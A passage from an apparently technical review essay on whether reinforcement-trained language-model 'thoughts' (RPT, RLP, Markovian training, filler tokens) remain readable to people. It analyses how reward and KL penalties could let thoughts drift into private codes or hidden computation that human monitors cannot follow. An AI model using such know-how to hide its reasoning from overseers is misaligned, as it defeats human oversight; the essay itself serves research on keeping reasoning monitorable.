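| Longest response allowed | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Thoughts per token | 8 | 16 |
| KL penalty | None | None |

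R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned to reason by imitating text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so it already wrote long deliberations in ordinary language before RPT began. But on the easiest of three sets of test tokens, it predicted the right token only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% when it predicted directly. In a test of the prompt that Dong and colleagues used for training, at least one of eight attempts was correct at only 8.5% of positions. Early in training, most groups of eight attempts therefore contained no success to learn from, and the model wrote the few successful thoughts in the style it already had.

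Over 1,000 training steps, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly after reasoning rose from 3.3% to 45.1%. Most of that rise probably comes from getting used to an unfamiliar task, since the gain over direct prediction is only 3.5 points. On the hardest tokens, accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for direct prediction. The training also raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

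Dong and colleagues list their choice of a reasoning model as a limitation. RLP starts from base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or to solve problems by reinforcement learning. It raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text gave 30.9%. A Nemotron model taken shortly before the end of its pretraining rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RPT to Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With equal computing power, the model averaged 35.7% after RPT and 42.9% after RLP. The RPT paper lacked this test on a base model, but we can't judge from a score how the model's thoughts read after RPT.

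A base model may still have been trained on a lot of written reasoning. Nemotron's pretraining data contained synthetic text from several other models, including DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-1.7B-Base already solved 54% of GSM8K problems before RLP, which suggests that it could already write out its working. Readable thoughts from these models are therefore weak evidence that the reward itself favours readable language.

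The prompts also make ordinary prose likely from the first attempt. RPT's prompt asks the model to reason step by step about the most probable next token. RLP's prompt asks it to "briefly think" about what should come next, then continue the text in the same style. Neither prompt asks for clarity, and the reward doesn't measure whether the model follows them. RPT's filter only selects which tokens to predict, so it doesn't determine which thoughts are kept.

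RLP drops the ordinary prediction loss that Quiet-STaR kept, and updates the model only through the tokens of its thoughts. It also sets the KL penalty to zero. The loss and the penalty might have kept the thoughts close to human writing. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried two small penalties, which lowered the average score from 42.2% to about 41.4% and used more memory. They judged the penalties by test scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the penalties changed how readable the thoughts were.

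A toy experiment shows how strongly the text a model trains on first can shape what reinforcement learning later produces. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits has odd or even parity. In one version, a quarter of the training examples showed the working bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The trained model likewise wrote out the working about a quarter of the time, and then it answered correctly. Otherwise it guessed and was right half the time.

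If training keeps only the correct attempts, those with working make up 0.25 of all attempts and correct guesses make up 0.375, so working appears in 0.25 / 0.625 = 40% of what remains. If a model imitates this new mixture, another round raises that share to 57%. When Tsilivis and colleagues ran reinforcement learning, accuracy quickly rose from chance to 100%, and the typical response grew from one token to fifty. The reward had amplified a form of working that was already in the text. RPT and RLP may well do the same with English deliberation. The toy task had only one kind of working, so it doesn't show whether a new notation would eventually have displaced the old one.

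### Reading the printed thoughts

Dong and colleagues print heavily cut excerpts from four thoughts. One is about a lesson on calculating the magnitude of a vector that breaks off after "we can go over some". The model writes that the text has just explained the formulas, lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common continuations, and raises the possibility that a new section is about to start. The thought is easy to follow, includes reasons for the candidates, and reads like someone guessing how a document continues rather than calculating a magnitude.

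In another example, the text compares two fractions and contains "6 x 4 = 24, 20 > 18", which fits a comparison of 5/6 and 3/4. In the printed parts of the thought, the model considers 5/3 and 4/6, then 5/6 and 4/3. It ends by saying that a space and a "4" come next, and answers "4". Each sentence is legible, but the fractions don't explain the answer. An experimenter could change the fractions in the thought and check whether the model still answers "4".

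A third thought is about scaling one circle to match another. The model sets up coordinates, suggests a factor of 30/13, writes "Wait, I'm a bit confused", and predicts that the next token is a space. It then writes "space." on line after line until the excerpt ends. This looks more like a breakdown than a private code. RPT rewards only a boxed guess, so a thought that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit gets no reward.

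Dong and colleagues counted keywords in 200 responses to describe the style of the thoughts more generally. When guessing the next word, the RPT model used phrases that signal a hypothesis, such as "probably", 161.8% more often than the starting model did when solving maths problems. But the two models were doing different tasks, and guessing the next word calls for "probably" more often than algebra does. Keyword counts also don't show whether the sentences around the keywords make sense.

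The RLP paper prints one thought in full. A news story about a Christmas ornament-making competition for West Virginia students breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model's thought begins, "The article is outlining contest logistics." It then predicts that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the winning classes receive or how the ornaments will be displayed, and ends with a reminder to "maintain the neutral news tone".

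The thought is clear but slightly off target, because the text stops mid-sentence and the model discusses the next sentence. It may have helped through the single word "receive", which would fit well after "will", but a reader can't tell without the true continuation or the thought's reward. The thought is only three sentences long, although RLP worked much better when longer thoughts were allowed. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 24.7% after RLP, well below the 34.0% it averaged without it. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%.

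### What the two papers measured

Hatamizadeh and colleagues came closest to measuring legibility. They read 50 thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant to the context. They chose the thoughts at random, which makes this better evidence than a few favourable examples. But they give no rating scale or count of exceptions, and they don't say how the same model wrote under the same prompt before RLP. Without that comparison, pretraining or the prompt could equally explain the lack of unproductive text, which they attribute to the reward. They also describe the thoughts as free of commentary on the text, which is hard to reconcile with a printed example that is almost entirely commentary.

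Neither paper edits a thought to test whether the prediction causally depends on it. RLP's reward resembles a test that removes the thought, since it compares a prediction made after thinking with one made without thinking. But the two predictions come from slightly different models, and the comparison treats the thought as a single block, so it can't show whether "receive" mattered more than the remark about news tone.

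Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report that RLP lowered Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.83 to 4.48. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. They take this as a sign that the thoughts carry useful information. But the figures compare the model before and after training, so some of the improvement could come from weight changes unrelated to the content of the thoughts. RPT's results have a similar gap because they compare the trained model's guesses after reasoning with the untrained model's direct predictions, and don't show how well the trained model would predict without reasoning first.

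### Training on written explanations

In an earlier method, *ToW* ("thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read the beginning of a text and explain what the next word should be. GPT-4o couldn't see that word, so it couldn't simply justify a known answer. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each explanation with the real next word, labelled the word as predictable, roughly predictable or unpredictable, and shortened the explanation. The researchers inserted about 73,000 of these notes into 6,000 documents and trained other models on the result with the ordinary next-token loss, so those models were trained directly on the notes' wording.

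In one of their examples, a lunch starts at noon and lasts two hours, and the next remark is that there was no flight after 2 pm. According to the note before "2", the word follows "by adding the duration of 2 hours to the start time of noon". A model that replaced "duration" with "lantern" in such a note would have a higher loss. Under RPT or RLP, the same substitution would not lower the reward if the prediction stayed the same.

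Shortening the notes from an average of 67 tokens to 14 improved the results. LLaMA3-8B scored 64.1% on CommonsenseQA with the short notes and 54.4% with the long ones. On GSM8K, it scored 40.0% with the short notes and 17.3% after training on the same documents without notes. The clearer notes were also more useful, but the longer notes contained more errors, so brevity may not explain all of the improvement.

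Supervising a note's wording doesn't guarantee that the note matters to the answer. Xu and colleagues found that their models sometimes repeated the same note throughout an answer, or wrote one after giving the answer. In one example published as a success, a question asks what the Alps, the Appalachians and the Himalayas are formed from. The model's note correctly predicts that the next word will be "ranges", but this has no bearing on the choice of "folded rock". *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar approach for whole documents, in which an existing model writes a long commentary on each document and a new model trains on both.

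### Later methods

Predicting the exact next token is a crude test of reasoning, because a sentence can continue in many sensible ways. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) raises this objection to the whole family of methods. If the page about Africa had continued with "northern Tanzania", the best thought in the table would have earned no reward under RPT. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) loosens the test by having the model predict the next phrase, sentence or step, while a second model judges whether the prediction agrees in meaning with the real text. The second model judges only the prediction, so the thought behind it can still take any form.

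Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, train a model to imitate written thoughts, then reward it for useful ones. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserts thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, and Llama-3-8B learns to imitate them. Llama then writes its own thoughts and continuations, and gpt-oss-120b rewards each continuation that matches the original well enough. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 4.8% to 22.2% after imitation, and to 33.9% after reinforcement learning. The thoughts grew longer as the reward rose. Tan and colleagues track the length of the thoughts and the reward, but neither measure can show whether the words changed meaning. Their design would suit a study of this semantic drift, since researchers could compare Llama's final thoughts with the human-readable ones it began by copying.

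Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that thoughts can almost disappear during training. They used question-and-answer data to train models that already followed instructions, and rewarded thoughts by the log-probability of a reference answer, much as RLP does with the next token. On maths problems with short answers, the thoughts shrank early in training and then recovered. On mathematical proofs, Llama's thoughts fell from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5, including about five tokens of formatting in each case. The models then predicted the proofs about as well as models trained to write them without any thought.

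At the start of training, shorter thoughts tended to go with higher log-probabilities, which explains why the thoughts initially shrank. It doesn't explain why they recovered for short answers but not for proofs. A stronger KL penalty, or a penalty for short thoughts, kept the thoughts long but made performance worse. RLP might avoid this problem because it predicts one token at a time and, unlike Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method, doesn't train the model directly on the answer. They suggest that a long answer may let the model do enough reasoning in its hidden states as it writes to make a separate thought unnecessary. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies next-token rewards to models built to reason in their hidden states, whose thoughts never become text.

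## Markovian training: when the thought is all the model has to go on

Without its mixing head, Quiet-STaR soon stopped using its thoughts, because it could predict well from the passage alone. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by taking the passage away. Their model reads a question or the opening of a text and writes a thought of limited length. It must then use only that thought to predict what comes next. In probability theory, a process is Markovian if its future depends only on its present state, and here the thought is the state.

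### Writing for a reader who can't see the question

The reward for a thought is

r = ln p(answer | thought) − ln p′(answer | thought′).

Here p is the model in training, and p′ is a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own thought′ from the same question. Neither term includes the question. If the model in training gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 based on its thought, and the frozen copy gives it 0.05 based on its own, the reward is ln 18, or about 2.89 nats.

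The frozen copy corrects for the difficulty of each question. In a 2025 version of the paper, the training compared each reward with a running average over earlier questions, so without the correction almost any thought about an easy question would have scored above average. The 2026 version samples several thoughts in parallel and rescales their rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Thoughts about the same question share the same frozen score, so it cancels out in the rescaling, as it does in RLP.

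The two versions also differ in which model reads the thought. In the 2025 version, training changed only the model that wrote the thought, and the original, unmodified Llama read it. A private code would have earned no reward unless the original Llama happened to understand it. In the 2026 version, the same weights write the thought and predict from it, and training improves both skills. The writer and reader can therefore adapt to each other, as Capone's speaker and listener did, which removes one reason for the thoughts to stay in ordinary language.

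The limit on length also pushes the model away from English, because a denser code would fit more information into the same number of tokens. Viteri and colleagues compare the thought to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Llama has about 128,000 different tokens, so each could in principle carry up to 17 bits of information. English prose carries far less per token, because a good model can predict many of its words.

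### What the model could do from its thoughts

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model already trained to follow instructions. Viteri and colleagues also trained a version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Test | Untrained, thought only | Trained, thought only | Trained, thought and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
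| MMLU, many subjects | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU. The differences on the other two tests were within the margin of error.

The untrained model's scores are low partly because its thoughts hit the length limit before they are finished. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model must find the difference. The untrained model writes out a long "Step 1" and "Step 2" and only gets as far as 10x = 120 before it is cut off. The trained model divides 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracts, and writes that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. Both thoughts are easy to read, so some of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning to finish within the limit.

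The 2025 version of the experiment is better evidence about readability because its reader was an ordinary Llama with no extra training. The writer learned to produce 150-token thoughts that this reader could use, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 35.9% to 69.1% in the best of three runs, and to 58.2% and 62.9% in the others.

A legible thought also lets a person find a mistake by checking its lines in order. In one example, which Viteri and colleagues did not hand-pick, Mistral 7B adds fifteen numbers one at a time. It writes that 609 + 95 = 694, when the sum is 704, then adds the remaining numbers correctly and arrives at 814 instead of 824.

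### Continuing a Wikipedia article

The experiment closest to pure prediction uses Wikipedia. In the 2025 version, Llama read the first 200 tokens of an article, wrote a 50-token thought and predicted the next 100 tokens from that thought. The thought was too short to contain the whole continuation. The prompt told the model that the thought would be its only context and included the line "Feel free to be creative in your thinking strategy!"

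The thoughts improved during training, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 8.2% to 10.5%. But Viteri and colleagues report that the pretrained model gets 16.9% right on the same stretch of an article without any context. They attribute this to the awkward format, which places the word "Answer:" between the thought and the text. The trained model clearly has not learned to use a thought to predict the next sentence, since it does worse with one than the pretrained model does with nothing.

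The 2026 version reports the average log-likelihood of a token instead. It rose from −3.200 to −2.564, raising the typical probability of a true token from about 4.1% to 7.7%. The model that could also see the passage scored only −2.900. Since that model had strictly more information, the difference probably reflects how well each model learned the format, so the content of the thoughts may not explain the whole gain. Qwen3 4B hardly improved, from −3.031 to −3.012.

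The published thoughts show what the model learned to do. One article describes Boones Mill, a town in Virginia, and breaks off after "According to the United States Census Bureau, the town has". The untrained model writes about scenic views and an economy based on agriculture, and stops mid-phrase. The trained model copies a sentence about the county and another about the highway, then ends with the same unfinished words as the article. The article's next words are "a total area of", which follow naturally from the end of that thought.

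In the later version, an article on cell death is cut off partway through the word "and". The trained thought contains a passage headed "Compressed text", which shortens the article and ends with the same broken "an". It then adds "Predicted next 50" and runs out of space. A person can follow both thoughts easily, but they only note what the model reading them needs to see and contain no reasoning about what the article will say next. Training to predict the text rewarded good copying, and the copies are readable because the source text was.

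### How much an unreadable thought must gain

Viteri and colleagues partly credit a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 for keeping the thoughts in English. We can calculate how strong that protection is.

Let p₀(c) be the original model's probability of writing thought c, r(c) its reward and b the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus b times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one thought to another can't improve the total, so r(c) − b ln(p(c)/p₀(c)) has to be the same for every thought. Rearranging gives

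p(c) ∝ p₀(c) × exp(r(c)/b).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in full. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

Suppose an unreadable thought is 1,000 times rarer than an English one at the start of training. If both get the same reward, it stays 1,000 times rarer. But at this penalty weight, a small increase in reward is enough to make it equally common. It needs an extra b × ln 1,000 = 0.1 × 6.91 = 0.69 nats, which means making the answer about twice as likely, since exp(0.69) is about 2.

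| How much rarer at the start | Extra reward needed | How many times likelier the answer must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.69 nats | 2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.38 nats | 4 |
| 10¹⁵ times | 3.45 nats | 32 |
| 10¹⁵⁰ times | 34.5 nats | 10¹⁵ |

The last two rows are for thoughts in which 15 or 150 tokens are each ten times less likely than the English alternative. If English already gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, nothing can make that answer more than 20 times likelier, so neither code could offset its penalty. A single odd word in an English sentence may well be 1,000 times rarer than the usual word, yet doubling the chance of the answer would offset the penalty. The penalty therefore protects well against a sudden switch to a wholly foreign code, but poorly against a few strange tokens that help a lot. It also measures only how likely the words are, so it barely penalizes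 semantic drift where the word was likely anyway.

The factor of two applies only if rewards are measured in nats. The 2026 version rescales them, so an unreadable thought must instead beat the English one by 0.69 standard deviations of the rewards in its batch. If the standard deviation is 2 nats, the unreadable thought must make the answer four times as likely as the English one does. If the thoughts are all about equally good and the standard deviation is 0.05 nats, it only has to make the answer 3.5% more likely. The protection is therefore weakest when the thoughts differ little in usefulness. These figures are approximate because the spread of rewards changes as the model learns.

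The formula describes the best solution, but training can reward an unreadable thought only after the model produces one. The 2025 GSM8K runs made this more likely by sampling at a temperature of 2.0, which flattens the model's probabilities. A token that is normally 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only about 32 times less likely.

None of this shows that the penalty kept the thoughts in English. Viteri and colleagues list scores for training variants that change how rewards are scaled and used, but not for one without the penalty. Mistral also wrote plain English when it learned long additions in 2025 with PPO, an algorithm that limits each update by a different method. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in June 2026 that the penalty can also make thoughts less faithful.

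### Damaging the thought

Because the answer must come from the thought, Viteri and colleagues expected damage to the thought to make the answer less likely. They deleted some of its characters, replaced characters with random ones, or cut text from the beginning or the end. They varied the damage from 0% to 100% and measured how much the log-probability of the true answer dropped. They then subtracted the drop for an untrained model's thought under the same damage.

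Suppose damaging the trained model's thought lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.20, while damaging the untrained model's thought lowers it from 0.10 to 0.08. The log probability falls by 1.39 and 0.22 nats respectively, so the trained model relies on its thought more, by 1.16 nats. On Wikipedia text, this difference grew during training.

At 100% damage, however, the test measures nothing beyond the reward. Both thoughts are then equally useless and give the answer a probability of, say, 0.01, so the difference is ln 80 − ln 10 = ln 8. This equals ln 0.80 − ln 0.10, the gap between the two intact thoughts, which the training was designed to increase. The informative results are those for light damage, where a thought could lose some of its text and still be useful.

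The 2026 version makes a better comparison, with a model trained in the same way that can still see the question. Corrupting the thought generally hurt the Markovian model more. This confirms that its answer depends more on the thought, but the design almost guarantees that result, since the other model can go back to the question when its thought is damaged. Arithmetic was an exception, where the Markovian models were more robust to damage, possibly because their thoughts repeat themselves. One of Llama's additions ends "683 + 78 = 761. The answer is 761.", so damage to one copy of the total leaves the other intact.

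In the 2025 version of the paper, when Mistral was trained on addition problems, cutting just the last 10% of its thought began to hurt performance fairly early in training. Viteri and colleagues infer that the model puts crucial steps or intermediate conclusions at the end. The simplest candidate is the answer itself, since up to 90% of the thoughts in the best arithmetic runs stated it.

These tests are weak evidence about legibility. A private code would also fail if someone deleted some of its characters, probably sooner than English would, because a dense code has no spare letters. A fragile thought could therefore be plain English, a code, or a bare number. Rewriting the thought in other words would be more revealing. If "divide the largest frog's weight by 10" became "take a tenth of the big frog's weight" and the answer stayed as likely, the model would be using something close to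 the meaning a person sees.

### Giving the thought to another model

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's thoughts to Mistral 7B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and measured the probability each model assigned to the true continuation or answer. As training went on, Llama's thoughts became more useful to all three, on both Wikipedia and GSM8K. Mistral's Wikipedia thoughts also became more useful to Llama.

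They infer from this that the thoughts contain general reasoning steps in natural language. GPT-2 is central to the argument because a model that small should be unable to pick up a sophisticated hidden message. Using different model families also matters. *CoT-X* (2025) tested eight models from two families and found that thoughts helped models in the same family more than models outside it, so helping a model from another family is the harder test.

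The inference is weaker than it looks, because models can interpret text in similar ways even when people find it meaningless. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for strings of tokens that would make the model Vicuna respond as it did to ordinary prompts. For "Describe the star formation process", the program found a jumble of word fragments that ends in "cation of stars efect". On the researchers' measure of how much a prompt's effect differs from the original's, the jumble scored 4.4 and a clear paraphrase by GPT-4 scored 16.3.

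They then gave 100 of these strings to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's responses earned the top mark for 75 strings, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Among models that differed only in size, strings found with large models also worked very well on small ones. Going from Llama to GPT-2 is also a move from a large model to a small one, so a small model's ability to use a text does not guarantee that people can read it.

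*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for texts that contain the facts needed to answer a question. When given versions of these texts that look like noise to a person, models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of maths problems.

These strings came from a search that didn't select for fluency, while Markovian training starts from English and penalizes moving away from it. The strings prove that unreadable text can transfer, but not that Markovian training is likely to produce it. Many of them also contain useful scraps of English, such as "stars". *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best had a larger share of English words. So transfer is some evidence that a text contains English, though a person may still be unable to follow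 it.

The size of the gain matters too. If a thought raises the log-probability of a continuation by 0.6 nats for Llama and by 0.2 for GPT-2, both curves rise, but two thirds of the benefit has not transferred. The missing benefit might come from a private signal that GPT-2 can't use, or GPT-2 might be worse at using even clear English. Giving both models a summary written by a person would help separate these explanations, because it would show how much less GPT-2 gains from ordinary English.

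### Would a bare answer pass the same test?

A thought consisting only of "The answer is 108" would be perfectly legible and would help every model in the experiment, and damaging it would ruin the prediction. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same objection using "the answer is 5", which is as short as possible but hardly counts as reasoning.

Markovian training doesn't rule this out for short answers. The model can see the question while it writes, so it could work out an answer in its hidden states and then write it down. On a multiple-choice test like ARC-Challenge, it would only need to write one letter. Viteri and colleagues recognise the danger and argue that a thought should be shorter than what it predicts, which holds for Wikipedia but not for the other tests. They say that the models didn't write bare answers in practice, because it is hard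 to get the answer without writing out steps. The examples of the frog and the additions support them. Still, a growing share of the GSM8K thoughts contained the correct answer word for word as training went on, and GPT-2 is very bad at arithmetic. Its improvement on GSM8K may come mostly from finding the number in the text.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers cut strong models' thoughts into ten pieces and gave weaker models the question with more and more of the pieces. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, the weaker models had to answer immediately. In 94.5% of the cases where a weaker model eventually succeeded with a correct thought, it first gave the right answer at or after the point where the thought stated it. The four weaker models differed widely in their own abilities, but their scores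 were almost the same, as we would expect if they were all copying.

When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of the first successes came before the thought stated the answer, so the unfinished thoughts contained usable reasoning that the quick-answer test had missed. In about half of these cases the useful part was an approach to the problem, and in most of the rest it was a concrete partial result. Viteri and colleagues used the quick-answer test. They could test continued reasoning by giving stronger models related to GPT-2 the first half of the frog thought, up to 120 / 10 = 12, and letting them finish.

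Copying doesn't explain every kind of transfer. On multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of the first correct quick answers came before the thought revealed the answer, largely because the weaker models already knew some of the answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* addresses the problem by averaging a weak model's accuracy over thoughts cut at many points, and by adding a second score that penalizes thoughts that reveal the answer in the first step.

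Another way is to have a language model remove every explicit answer from a thought before other models read it, as Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) did in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* On medical calculations, five models agreed with one another 25% of the time without a shared thought and up to 66% of the time with one, though sometimes on a wrong answer. So a thought can steer other models by its content even when it doesn't state the answer.

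Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with a reward for correct answers only. Other models agreed more often after reading the trained models' thoughts. The rate rose from 11% to 39% for the first model and from 25% to 46% for the second. The first model's thoughts had become more persuasive, but the models reading them were no more accurate than before.

### What human readers would add

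Viteri and colleagues write that they tested readability only through other models. They suggest a study in which people read the thoughts and try to predict the answers, but they left it for later because of its cost.

The evidence on whether tests with other models can replace tests with people is mixed. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate thoughts from four sources. Thoughts that made other models agree more tended to get better ratings for clarity, but with only four sources, this could easily be chance. Thoughts from the open model GPT-OSS-20B led other models to correct answers 39% of the time, compared with 38% for those from DAPO-Qwen-32B, yet people found the GPT-OSS-20B thoughts significantly less clear.

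*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found a sharper difference between what helps models and what people find easy to read. The researchers trained four small models on different kinds of written reasoning about dates and events. Training on DeepSeek-R1's raw thoughts gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. A hundred people then rated the texts, and gave DeepSeek-R1's thoughts the lowest marks. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they rated these thoughts 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for summaries of the same thoughts and 4.84 for short, correct derivations made by a program. This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because text that is good to train on isn't necessarily good to answer from. But it does show that English text can be useful to models and still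 tire people out.

Both studies collected opinions, and readers can feel that they understand a text when they don't. The test that Viteri and colleagues propose would check what readers can do with the text, but it would be useful only if the stated answer were removed. With "108" removed, someone who hadn't seen the question could still work out 120 − 12 from the frog thought, but could do nothing with a thought that said only "The answer is". For Wikipedia, readers could choose the true continuation from several candidates, once with Llama's trained thought and once with its untrained one. The experimenters could then compare how much the trained thoughts helped people with how much they helped GPT-2. If they helped GPT-2 but not people, they would be helping through something other than their ordinary meaning.

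Viteri and colleagues also mention that such predictions could become part of the reward. Training would then directly favor thoughts that people can use. This reward would have the same loophole as the machine tests, though, since a thought that ended "The answer is 761" would let any reader predict the answer and so earn the full reward.

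## Pause and filler tokens: thinking without saying anything

Markovian training forces a thought to contain all the information needed for the answer, but some language models answer more questions correctly when a mere row of dots is placed between the question and the answer. Researchers call a token without content a filler token, or a pause token if it is a special symbol that the model learns for this purpose. Filler is usually the same for every question, so a person who studied it would learn nothing about the answer. The code that Ramji and colleagues taught their models is different because the model picks the tokens to suit each problem.

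### How an empty token adds computation

A transformer with 24 layers that has read 20 tokens computes 20 hidden states in each layer, or 480 in total, before it predicts the next token. Ten pause tokens after the question add another 240. Each new hidden state can draw on the question, and the answer can draw on all of them.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested whether models can learn to use this extra room. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They inserted copies of a pause token at random places, making up a tenth of each sequence. The training loss skipped predictions of the pauses, so the models learned to predict only the real words. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses after each question, and ignored the models' outputs before the last pause.

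The larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but only 1 point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Most of the gain came from the pauses when answering, since a model given pauses only in pretraining clearly improved on just two tasks.

Adding pauses to an ordinary pretrained model during fine-tuning worked much less well, with smaller gains on about five tasks and a lower score on GSM8K. Plain full stops, given to a model that had never trained with pauses, did nothing. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that later training can't easily undo this. They were surprised that the smaller model improved on fewer tasks, since it might seem to need the help more. It may have lacked the capacity to do several things with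 the extra hidden states.

### Dots in place of working

These experiments didn't compare pauses with written working on a problem that needs one or the other. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) introduced such a problem. In its main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the strings 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

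The written working lists a result for each pair, starting with 70 for 05 and 75, then 27, 18, 97 and 88 for the next four pairs. The last pair, 22 and 13, adds up to 35. Adding 75 to that gives zero, so the working shows 75 instead of the sum. In the filler version, dots replace all of this.

Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer Llama models with 34 million parameters from scratch. They also used an easier task, 2SUM-Transform, in which the model counts pairs that add up to zero. The digits in the list have been shifted, and a code at the end reveals how. The filler in this task is a copy of the question with dots in it.

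| Task | No extra tokens | Filler | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The models without extra tokens scored 66%, close to random guessing, even though they trained for five times as many steps. With only six strings, models could learn 3SUM without dots, so the dots mattered only when the problem was too large for the network to solve directly.

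To test whether the model used the dots to compute its answer, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the model had 60% of them. That fits the pair-by-pair method in the written working. A list of 14 strings has 91 different pairs, so the full 184 dots were about twice as many as the model needed for one dot per pair.

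The models had to be taught to use dots this way. Half of their training examples showed the written pair sums, and predicting each sum gave the model detailed feedback on the intermediate steps. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with no extra tokens. When the written examples instead checked one digit of a triple and went on to the next only if the first added up to zero, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. So the models learned to compute while writing dots from written steps that anyone with the key could read, much as Ramji and colleagues needed English to teach their code.

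### Wide but not deep

The two kinds of written working differ in whether one step has to wait for another. In the first kind, the work is parallelizable. The sum of 05 and 75, for example, doesn't depend on the sum of 22 and 13, so the model can compute each sum at a separate dot in the same layer. In the next layer, it can look for a string that completes each pair. In the second kind, a step depends on the result of an earlier one, so the work is serial.

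More dots don't let a model take more serial steps. A result can return to the first layer only through the text, and a written number can carry it there, but a dot is the same whatever the result was. According to Goyal and colleagues, with L layers and M pauses, the longest chain of dependent operations is still about L, while with M written tokens it is about M × L. For a model with 60 layers and 100 tokens, that is about 60 operations with pauses and 6,000 with written tokens.

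A model might be asked where a ball under one of five cups ends up after someone swaps the cups a thousand times. If the model writes out its steps, each line can record the ball's position after one more swap, which a row of dots can't do. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with any reasonable number of filler tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most theorists believe that tracking the cups through arbitrarily many swaps is outside this class.

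*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives an exact result for parity, the task on which Tsilivis and colleagues' models wrote out their working bit by bit. Written working needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of bits, but the number of dots needed would grow faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. The proof covers an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to a single token. Attention heads in real models can combine many tokens at once, so the exact bound may not hold for them.

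Korbak and colleagues base their argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text on this limit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure how long a chain of steps can get without passing through anything readable. Looped layers can increase that length. A chain short enough to fit into the layers doesn't need any text, and today's large models have many more layers than the four in Pfau and colleagues' model.

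### Filler in frontier models

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit from filler tokens in the commercial models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau and colleagues warned against extrapolating such results to larger models, though they expected a benefit only if ordinary text contained enough examples of reasoning steps that can be done in parallel for models to learn from.

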